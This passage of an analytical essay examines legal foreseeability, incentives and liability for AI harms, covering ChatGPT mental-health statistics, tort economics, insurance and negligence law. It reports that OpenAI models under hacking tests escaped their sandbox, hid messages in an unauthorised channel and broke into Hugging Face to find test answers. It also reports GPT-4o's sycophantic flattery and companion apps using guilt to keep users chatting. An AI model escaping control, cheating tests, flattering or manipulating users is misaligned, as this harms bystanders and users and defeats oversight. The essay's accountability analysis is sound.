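Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT gives a seriously harmful reply to one in 100,000 of these people each week. The company should expect 12 such replies a week. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of a harmful reply to each person and *n* is the number of people. In this example, that chance is more than 99.999%. If the rate were one in a million, the chance would be about 70% in one week and above 99% over four weeks.

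Failures are not really independent, because users are all talking to the same few models. A bad update could raise the risk for everyone at once, so harmful replies may come in clusters, even though their average rate over the long run stays the same.

The estimate of 0.15% is also uncertain, because a small error in detecting something this rare can greatly change the total. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would account for two thirds of the total. But even if only a tenth of the flagged users were correctly flagged, that would still be 120,000 people a week.

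The figure also doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people it counts would have been just as desperate without ChatGPT, and some may have found help through it. OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%, which by its own measure left 20–35% of them.

OpenAI could have foreseen the problem without this estimate. Official US surveys find that about one adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year. Any company with hundreds of millions of users could have worked out that some of them would bring it up.

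The biggest developers have so many users that almost anything that can happen will happen, so foreseeability largely fails to separate the careful companies from the careless ones. When a danger is common and well known, these developers will rarely be able to say that they expected no harm at all, and the argument will be about what they did to reduce it.

### Why users cannot be expected to predict a model

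Rane argues that ordinary people cannot reliably foresee what an AI model will do, but that its developer can learn to. People predict one another fairly well because they share a biology, many experiences and often a culture. They use the same skill on chatbots, and it misleads them. In people, fluent speech usually goes with good sense, so a fluent model seems trustworthy. Training can make this worse because human raters mark down the mistakes they notice, but miss those that sound right and may even reward them. The finished model is therefore likely to make errors that people are bad at spotting.

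Developers cannot work out a model's behaviour from first principles either, but they have the model, the computing power to test it and staff employed to examine it. They also know to expect surprises. Rane thinks they lack a reason to look hard or to share what they find. The paradox in her title is that the people best placed to foresee the harm have the least incentive to do so.

She proposes to change this with two presumptions for regulators and two for courts. Regulators should assume that people will credit AI systems with human qualities, and that developers need incentives to test for safety and share the results. These could be legal requirements or, in some cases, protection from liability. Courts should presume that AI behaves differently from people and less predictably, and that nobody should use it for decisions with a significant chance of harming someone. A developer could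 rebut a presumption by showing that:

- it has published analyses of the full range of the model's behaviour, including the ways it is likely to fail;
- independent testers have tried the model on a representative sample of real uses, and nobody has removed the bad results;
- outsiders can check the data and code behind the tests, in confidence if necessary;
- someone reviews the model again before it goes into a use that the earlier tests did not cover.

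Under these rules, Uber could not have blamed Herzberg for failing to guess that a computer was driving. It would have had to show that it gave her enough warning, for instance with a clear sign on the car, and that she should have expected the car to drive erratically.

Developers argue in their own defence that AI is unpredictable. Rane tells courts the same, but adds that the unpredictability is well known, so a developer that releases a model knowing this should have to show what it did to find out how the model behaves.

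Some of her claims go too far. She writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish any tests of how their models could go wrong, but all three publish reports on their major models, often called system cards, which describe tests and risks, though they may leave a lot out. Anthropic also published the story of the tungsten cubes. No developer could describe the full range of behaviour of a general-purpose model. And the presumption against using AI for risky decisions would cover even a system that reads scans more accurately than a tired doctor, at least until its developer had produced the evidence.

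It is also unclear whom disclosure should protect. Rane suggests that a company that shares its test results may be less responsible for later accidents, because it has made them easier to foresee. Regulators, deployers and other experts can act on such results. But if ordinary people cannot predict how a model will behave, a long technical report will not help a father with a sick child, and publishing one should not shift the blame to him. Rane thinks a simple warning label would be far from enough.

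Many users have by now caught a chatbot in a mistake, but knowing that a model is sometimes wrong is not enough for them to know when it is wrong.

### Dividing foresight along the supply chain

Many harms also involve a deployer, which knows things the developer does not. *Locating fault for AI harms* (Fraser and Suzor, 2025) draws on system safety, an engineering approach that looks for the causes of accidents in how people, machines and organisations work together. The paper treats a hazard as a set of conditions rather than a single wrong output with a technical cause. These conditions include what the system lets people do, where they use it and how the companies involved are organised. A court can then ask which of these conditions each company could have seen and changed.

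Fraser, in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, applies foreseeability to companion chatbots. Some users have harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it. Nobody could have foreseen each message, but people could see the danger without knowing anything about neural networks, because companies marketed some of these products to people with mental health problems and made them available to children, with personas such as "possessive girlfriend" and few limits on what users could create.

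In the pharmacy case, the developer was best placed to know how often its model gets doses wrong, and the pharmacy to know that worried parents would ask about their children and trust an answer under its name. The father knew his daughter's age but had no reason to think that a pharmacy's assistant would recommend a dose without asking how old she was. The danger came from combining a model that makes such errors with a website where parents rely on it, so neither company could see all of it unless they talked to each other.

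The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, set out how it thinks English courts would divide responsibility in such cases in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement does not bind any court. According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to owe a duty of care for "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses". Such a model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen any particular one.

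Companies that make narrower products are more exposed to liability. The developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. Even a hospital that took all reasonable care might have to pay for a fault in such a tool, and then try to recover some of the money from the developer.

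An injured user may be partly at fault too. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's examples of someone who ignores the instructions or fails to step in when errors first appear. This defence would let a court reduce that person's damages but not refuse them altogether. The taskforce expects it to matter mainly when people use AI for business.

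A&O Shearman points out that this leaves companies that build products on someone else's model in the "squeezed middle", because they may have to compensate their customers without being able to pass the cost on to the model's developer. They may also take on a duty by sending out updates to fix known risks. A&O Shearman thinks this gives them only a weak incentive not to fix them, because a company that leaves a known fault alone is more likely to hurt someone and to look careless afterwards.

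The taskforce's view of general-purpose models is reasonable for obscure uses but less convincing for common ones, which are foreseeable however many other uses the model has. After October 2025, OpenAI could not have said that it did not expect people to talk to ChatGPT about suicide. "Insufficiently tested" is also ambiguous. It makes sense if it refers to a business that puts a model to a new use without checking that it works. If it also covered a developer's own failure to test adequately, developers could reduce their duties by testing less.

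The taskforce is similarly reluctant to blame developers for what criminals do with their models. It compares a general-purpose model to a knife, whose maker knows some buyers may use it violently. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage.

The statement is stricter about AI that acts on its own. It says the developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for the resulting harm, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Because the exception refers to a "kind" of act, applying it again depends on how one describes what happened.

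### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, and had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face initially reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. It found no evidence of changes to its public models.

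OpenAI developed these models and was their only user, so no deployer shares the responsibility, and Hugging Face was a bystander. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, shows that the company had seen warning signs well before the break-in. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, put together a timeline from the company's disclosures:

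- On 26 May an internal team saw a model reach the internet without permission and use an unauthorised channel for messages. Nobody shut the work down.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research environment. Staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July another alert revealed that the models had gained control of an internal system. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July.
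- Between 10 and 13 July the models broke into Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, after a further alert, OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible. It found the last active copy of a research model still running on 29 July.

"Unprecedented" is a fair description only of the exact route the models took, which combined several weaknesses that nobody had known about and which no engineer could have predicted. The kind of failure was familiar. OpenAI writes that AI systems have found ways to cheat on their tasks for at least a decade, and its own staff had watched these models break their restrictions since May. By 5 July, the kind of injury was foreseeable too. The company was testing the models' ability to hack, with reduced safeguards, and knew that they had taken over one of its own systems. It could have foreseen that an outside company might be harmed, even without knowing that the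 victim would be Hugging Face.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. A strange result in May was presumably one of many, and Nguyen and colleagues chose the events in their timeline knowing the outcome. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that such testing was "totally normal" and that people had done it for years. But in his view, the models had become capable enough for a failed test to damage real systems. This is at best a partial defence, because OpenAI ran these tests to find out how capable the models were, and so had particular reason to consider that they might be more dangerous than earlier ones.

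Another of OpenAI's explanations is that the people who handled the July security incident did not know about the unauthorised messages or understand what they meant. This is the problem of many hands inside a single company. Their ignorance may excuse the individual managers, but it hardly excuses the company, which could have ensured that a report of a model breaking out of its restrictions reached the people deciding whether to continue.

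In its August statement, OpenAI accepted much of this. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It now requires such monitoring for comparable tests and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

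### Why critics reject the word "rogue"

News reports, such as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), often said that the models had "gone rogue". Nguyen and colleagues object that this makes the models sound like independent agents with their own intentions, when people at OpenAI set the models' goals and chose the safeguards. They would rather treat the incident as an ordinary failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable. They warn that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved may end up making the company's defence for it.

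Experts whom Scientific American interviewed disagreed about whether the system had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said that it had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating, and had not gone rogue. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was accurate if it means only that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended. Hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

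Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points to the opposite mistake, complaining that few people seem ready to acknowledge the implications of what it calls the first publicly known attack of this kind by an autonomous AI system. The complaint is justified because the models took steps that no person had told them to take, and anyone trying to prevent the next incident needs to understand why.

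Calling the models "rogue" in Hobbhahn's sense does not help OpenAI's case on foreseeability. A man whose dog has already escaped from the garden twice cannot excuse a bite by saying that the dog acted on its own. Hobbhahn uses "rogue" to describe how far the models departed from their instructions, and OpenAI had evidence of such departures for more than six weeks before the break-in.

Nguyen and colleagues also find it telling that OpenAI fired three researchers who had warned about its internal processes. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to report problems, and a company that discourages such reports will foresee fewer harms.

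Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but said he was not taking legal action at the time, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). Several official investigations have since begun. OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. The developers of those models have had public notice of the danger since July 2026, so they will find it harder to call a similar break-in unprecedented.

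## How commercial incentives shape design and testing

A developer that foresees a harm still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Economists who study tort law treat this decision as a sum. Let *x* be what a firm spends on precautions, *p(x)* the chance of harm once it has spent that much, *L* the loss if the harm happens, and *q* the share of the loss that the firm expects to pay. A firm that cares only about money chooses the *x* that minimises

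x + q·p(x)·L

The best *x* for society minimises x + p(x)·L. This is the same sum with *q* set to 1, because somebody bears the whole loss even if the firm pays none of it.

### The Hand formula and a worked case

The best-known legal version of this comparison comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner had a duty to take a precaution if the burden of taking it, B, was less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Economists usually take P to be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. On that reading, care requires any precaution that costs less than the expected loss it prevents.

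*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care after comparing the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. A developer therefore cannot defend skipping a test just by showing that its competitors skip it too.

Suppose a developer can run a $2 million test before release, and fixing what the test finds would cut the chance of a $50 million loss from 10% to 4%.

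| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | $0 | $2 million |
| Expected harm | $5 million | $2 million |
| Total cost to everyone | $5 million | $4 million |
| Total cost to a firm that expects to pay a quarter of losses | $1.25 million | $2.5 million |

The test costs $2 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm, so care requires it. But the firm in the last row skips it because testing would save only $0.75 million in expected payments. The firm would break even at *q* = 2/3.

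A firm that can adjust its spending on precaution stops when the next dollar would save it only a dollar in expected payments. If the firm pays a quarter of the losses, that dollar would prevent $4 of expected harm.

A court might excuse the firm from all liability if it had run the test. Testing would then save the firm all the damages it expected to pay, and the break-even point would drop to 40%. A firm that expected to pay 25% would still skip the test.

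Real developers don't have these numbers. Nobody knows the chance of a rare failure in a new model to within a few percentage points, and the people who estimate it often work for the company that wants to release the model. The formula is more useful for showing the direction in which commercial incentives push developers than for calculating a safety budget.

### Why a firm may expect to pay only part of the loss

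Many victims never learn that a model contributed to their injury. Others cannot prove it, or lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. A firm also cannot pay more than it has, which the economist Steven Shavell called "the judgment proof problem" in 1986. Even if a start-up with $20 million is certain to lose in court, the test in the example saves it only 6% of that amount, or $1.2 million, and is not worth buying.

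The largest developers could easily pay $50 million, but their assets also have a limit. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus for its 2026 stock market debut that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry. Once a loss is big enough to ruin a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the loss is ten times bigger. The nuclear industry has had this problem for decades. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for a reactor accident at the maximum insurance available to it, and Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not limit the actual damage.

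Competition adds a cost that the simple sum leaves out. Suppose the test delays the release by two weeks, and the firm expects to lose $4 million in profit to a rival during that time. With the delay, the test costs the firm $6 million, so the firm would skip it even if it expected to pay for all the harm. But most of that $4 million is not a loss to society, because the rival earns it and customers still get a model. A court that counted it as part of the burden would allow competition to lower the standard of care. Delay harms society only if people go without something valuable, such as a tool that finds cancers earlier.

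In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI, each able to move faster by neglecting safety. They found that adding teams, or giving teams more information about one another's progress, could increase the danger. They assumed an enormous prize for coming first, so the model fits a race towards much more powerful AI better than the market for customer service assistants.

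### When it pays not to know

A test can also hurt the firm that runs it, because the results become evidence. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, who expects disputes over AI hacking to depend on what developers knew, how well they understood the possible consequences and what guardrails they had. He compares a developer to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked, not intending an attack but knowing one could happen.

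In the worked case, suppose the test report would make it easier for victims to win. Without the test, the firm expects to pay a quarter of a $5 million expected loss, or $1.25 million. The test reduces the expected loss to $2 million but raises the share the firm expects to pay. If that share exceeds 62.5%, the firm expects to pay more with the test than without it, and would be better off refusing the test even if it were free.

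Rane argues that this is one reason the people best placed to foresee a harm may not look for it. Failing to look can itself be careless, but a plaintiff who has to prove what a missing test would have found has a weaker case than one who has a test report showing the harm.

Kierans and colleagues think developers can also have an incentive to keep good records, because these reduce a careful developer's exposure to liability. Their main support is research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that thorough documentation of governance could reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. This is useful evidence of what professionals expect, but a software company can often choose to stay ignorant of risks, which is harder for nuclear operators because they work under close inspection.

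### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good sense. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's unusually detailed account of what went wrong, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had 500 million weekly users at the time.

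During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

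Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. He was commenting on OpenAI's account, in which the company had described the signal as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. The signal can be both useful and risky. People like being told they are right, so a thumbs-up is weaker evidence of a good answer than a thumbs-down is of a bad one.

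Before release, the company ran its standard tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those given the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk "for a while".

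The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said that the model felt slightly off. Managers had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. They released it, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test future models for sycophancy before release and to block a release if it found the problem, even if users in an A/B test liked the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. That would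 be an improvement, but people can remain satisfied for years with advice that harms them.

OpenAI's evidence for releasing the new version was a measure of how much users liked it, which is roughly what a company that sells subscriptions wants to maximise. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial had also been more likely to return to the new version each day. A company with less interest in that result might have given the testers more time to find out what was bothering them. However, the testers' doubts were vague, and nothing in this account proves that OpenAI knowingly traded safety for revenue.

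This kind of harm was also foreseeable. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had found sycophancy in five leading assistants and shown that human raters sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A test for sycophancy would have cost little compared with training the model, and under the Hand formula OpenAI should have had one.

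OpenAI deserves credit for reversing the update quickly. This correction was easier than most because users everywhere could see the flattery and an earlier version was ready to use. If the update had instead made ChatGPT slightly less accurate about children's medicine doses, there would have been no wave of complaints over the weekend.

### Testing time, engagement and companions

Some evidence suggests that companies shorten tests under competitive pressure, but much of it comes from unnamed employees. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests for the original GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. The company denied cutting corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of a later model had less than a week, while one person who had tested GPT-4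 in 2023 remembered having six months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. A shorter test is not necessarily worse, so these reports are stronger evidence of schedule pressure than of harm.

In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions included publicly acknowledging the change and keeping its protections stronger than the rival's. The clause still makes OpenAI's precautions depend partly on what its competitors do, as the racing model would predict.

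Anthropic recently delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* The delay is a counterexample to the claim that competition leaves developers no choice. The request for mandatory checks is what one would expect from a company that is willing to be careful but doesn't want to lose customers to rivals that aren't.

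Engagement is harder to judge, because a useful product and a habit-forming one both bring people back. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, but did pay attention to whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly. According to the New York Times report, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October that the company faced severe competition, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Growth targets are ordinary in business, but they become worrying if the people pursuing them also decide how warm and agreeable the model should be.

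*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states allege that the company used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. They also allege that it rushed from one model to the next with insufficient safety testing, while telling parents that its products were safe. These allegations are unproven, and because the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, they are closer to one accusation than to eight independent ones.

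OpenAI's own account supports only part of the claim. It confirms that user approval influenced training and that the release tests missed sycophancy, but it does not show that anyone wanted users to become dependent.

Companion apps sell conversation with an artificial friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how six popular apps responded when users said goodbye. In about two out of five farewells, the app replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. In controlled experiments, such replies kept people chatting after they had said goodbye, sometimes many times longer than an ordinary farewell did. People often stayed because they were curious or angry rather than enjoying themselves. The study could not show whether the companies had designed the tactics or the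 models had picked them up in training. Either way, a developer that checked its app's replies to goodbyes would have found any such tactics. One of the six apps used none, so a company can sell a companion app without them.

### Reputation and business customers

An accident can cost a firm more than damages. Uber suspended its road tests after one of its self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020, although the unit was also losing a great deal of money. If customers leave after an accident, the firm can lose more than the victims did, which would put its *q* in the formula above 1.

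Reputation works poorly as an incentive for safety, however, when customers cannot tell companies apart. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A careless company would then bear only part of the damage from its accident, and its careful competitors would bear the rest. This gives developers a reason to want stricter rules for one another but weakens their reason to spend money on their own tests.

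Business customers can examine a model more closely than the public can, and they can negotiate terms. Anthropic courts them by emphasising safety, and a few large customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, provide much of its revenue. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company has also given customers uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses without an upper limit. An indemnity makes the developer bear more of the losses it covers, so if the pharmacy chain had one for medical errors, the developer would have more reason to test its model on doses. But the pharmacy would be negotiating for itself. The father and his daughter would have no say in the terms, and they would benefit only to the extent that their injuries would cost the pharmacy money.

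Large customers can also press for fewer safeguards. Anthropic lost business because it refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and the company has asked for a rehearing. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned the dispute could also lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protection.

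### What insurers can and cannot do

Insurers have long made buildings safer by charging less for those with sprinklers, and they could do the same for AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD, argues that insurers should reward good practice rather than refuse to cover AI. To set a price, an insurer would have to ask how a developer tests its models, and could compare many firms' answers.

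Insurance can only pass on liability that already exists. In the worked case, an insurer covering the firm's quarter of the losses would expect to pay $1.25 million without the test and $0.5 million with it. It could therefore offer a discount of at most $0.75 million for testing, the same amount the firm would have saved without insurance, so the firm would still skip the $2 million test. Insurance strengthens the incentive to test if the insurer knows the risk better than the firm does, or if it refuses to sell cover without a test and the firm cannot operate uninsured.

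Many insurers have chosen to withdraw cover instead. The Insurance Services Office, a private body that drafts standard policies, has issued optional clauses that exclude generative AI. According to Carrier Management (2026), one clause removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy covering a firm's products and completed work. Another removes cover for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with "absolute" AI exclusions in policies that protect directors and professionals, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The article also reports that the office's forms underlie about 82% of US property and casualty policies, so the optional clauses could spread quickly. Insurers have asked state regulators to approve such exclusions, and PYMNTS reports that Florida,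 Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests.

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns that insurers' retreat could slow the adoption of AI. Its effect on safety depends on who loses the cover. A rich company without insurance has to pay for accidents itself and may take more care, but a small one may go bankrupt, which leaves the victims unpaid and does little to improve its testing beforehand. The exclusions also affect deployers. If the pharmacy's policy excluded injuries from generative AI, the chain would have good reason to demand an indemnity from the developer or to keep the model away from questions about doses.

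### What developers tell investors

A company must disclose the risks of investing in it before it sells shares to the American public. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus, made public on 26 October 2026, ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The company warned that its models might improve too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that it might become less able to measure how well they follow its intentions as they get better at hiding their behaviour.

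Some of the most specific warnings concern liability for agents. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), based on a copy of Anthropic's prospectus that the news agency saw in September, reported that customers and users might bring claims over the agents' actions. Anthropic's agents can have deep access to a customer's systems and run for days at a time. They could delete data or move money in ways the customer might be unable to undo. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the company told investors that its contractual limits on liability might not be "enforceable or adequate". The company also said the law was unsettled on whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and on when they bind the business that deployed it.

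Companies have a legal motive to warn investors of every danger they can think of, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk that was disclosed before they bought shares. A long list of warnings is therefore not proof of care, but it may still matter to people other than shareholders. A developer that told investors in 2026 that its agents might delete a customer's data could hardly tell that customer in 2027 that the loss was unforeseeable.

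Investors also care about the harm a company expects to pay for, in damages or lost business, and this is what a prospectus covers. In the formula it is *q·p·L*, whereas the public bears *p·L*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to the public and proposes a second prospectus for them. The complaint is fair, but it is really about securities law, which requires companies to disclose only *q·p·L*. If courts and legislators raised *q*, the two prospectuses would become more alike.

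### How developers see their own responsibility

The people who build models do not usually think in terms of expected payments. For an early study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. All six called ethics useful but said that their development practices did not take it into account. They worried about harm and took some steps to prevent it, but left the main responsibility with the user. They mostly understood their own responsibility as obeying the law, satisfying customers and avoiding financial loss.

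The interviewees also thought that users, such as workers on the floor of a paper plant, had little need to know how the systems worked. Vakkuri and colleagues noted that this contradicted the expectation that the same users would judge the system's suggestions critically. The exception was a developer of medical AI, who felt directly responsible for some users' well-being and worked under strict regulation. The six interviews predate ChatGPT and do not represent today's industry, but the attitude did not disappear at once.

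David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many did not think the questions in responsible AI guidelines were theirs to answer. They worked on one component and assumed that whoever worked on the system before or after them would deal with any harm.

Some companies employ people to raise ethical concerns about their products. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues found that these employees struggled to get attention in organisations focused on product launches, and to express their concerns in the metrics managers used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they relied on. In 2025, OpenAI's expert testers had much the same difficulty when they had only a feeling that something was off to weigh against a successful A/B test.

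## How the law turns foreseeable harm into liability

To win compensation, an injured person must prove more than that the developer should have foreseen the harm. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, negligence is the claim most widely available. The claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach was both a factual and a proximate cause of the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of damage. Abungu notes that American courts examine foreseeability at three stages (duty, breach and proximate cause), and the question changes slightly each time.

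### A negligence claim, stage by stage

Suppose the girl in the pharmacy case sues the developer through her parents. A judge first decides whether the developer owed her a duty of care. Manufacturers once escaped such claims by arguing that they had no contract with the victim. Benjamin Cardozo, a judge on New York's highest court, rejected that argument in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), holding that a carmaker owed a duty to anyone its carelessness would foreseeably endanger. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), he used foreseeability to narrow the duty. A railway guard dislodged a passenger's package, which turned out to contain fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. William Andrews, dissenting, thought that people owe a duty of care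 to everyone, and that foreseeability belongs at the proximate cause stage, where a jury can consider it.

American courts still disagree about when to consider foreseeability and how narrowly to define the harm. Abungu relies on a 2011 survey by the law professor Jonathan Cardi, who found that most states consider foreseeability at the duty stage and that most of those states look closely at the particular injury or risk. A few, including Arizona and Wisconsin, leave foreseeability to the jury at later stages. Opacity helps the developer much more if the judge defines the harm narrowly.

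At the breach stage, a jury decides whether the developer was careless, given how likely and serious the foreseeable harm was and what precautions were available. Most state courts do not require the exact injury to be foreseeable. Cardi gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they took the same risk.

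Breach concerns the developer's conduct, so the parents can point to a missing test even though they cannot point to a faulty line of code. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, names two duties that developers owe, which are to build a reliable system and to give adequate instructions for using it. It is hard to decide when a system is reliable enough. A tool that misses fewer tumours usually raises more false alarms, and at some point further training costs more than it is worth. Herbosch adds that a developer is not negligent merely because a competitor's system performs better. For children's medicines, an excessive dose is much worse than an unnecessary call to a pharmacist, and a careful developer would design its tests to reflect that difference.

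Opacity causes more trouble at the next stage, proving factual cause. The parents must show that their daughter would more likely than not have escaped injury if the developer had taken proper care. As Herbosch points out, even a well-trained model sometimes makes harmful errors, so the error alone does not prove that carelessness caused it.

Suppose the model recommends a dangerous dose in 5 of every 10,000 conversations about children's medicines, and proper testing would have reduced this to 2. Without better evidence about the girl's own case, the chance that carelessness caused her injury is 60%, and her parents succeed on this point. If testing would have reduced the rate only to 3 in 10,000, the chance is 40%. Every injured family would lose, even though the developer's carelessness caused 40% of the injuries.

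Some courts avoid this result in medical cases with a doctrine called "loss of chance", which compensates patients for a reduced chance of recovery. Herbosch thinks courts should apply it to AI in medicine too, but it would not help people whom AI injures outside medicine.

An expert could get better evidence by putting the father's question to the released model and to a corrected version, many times each, and comparing the answers. This would not require anyone to understand the mechanism, but the expert would need a record of the conversation and access to both versions.

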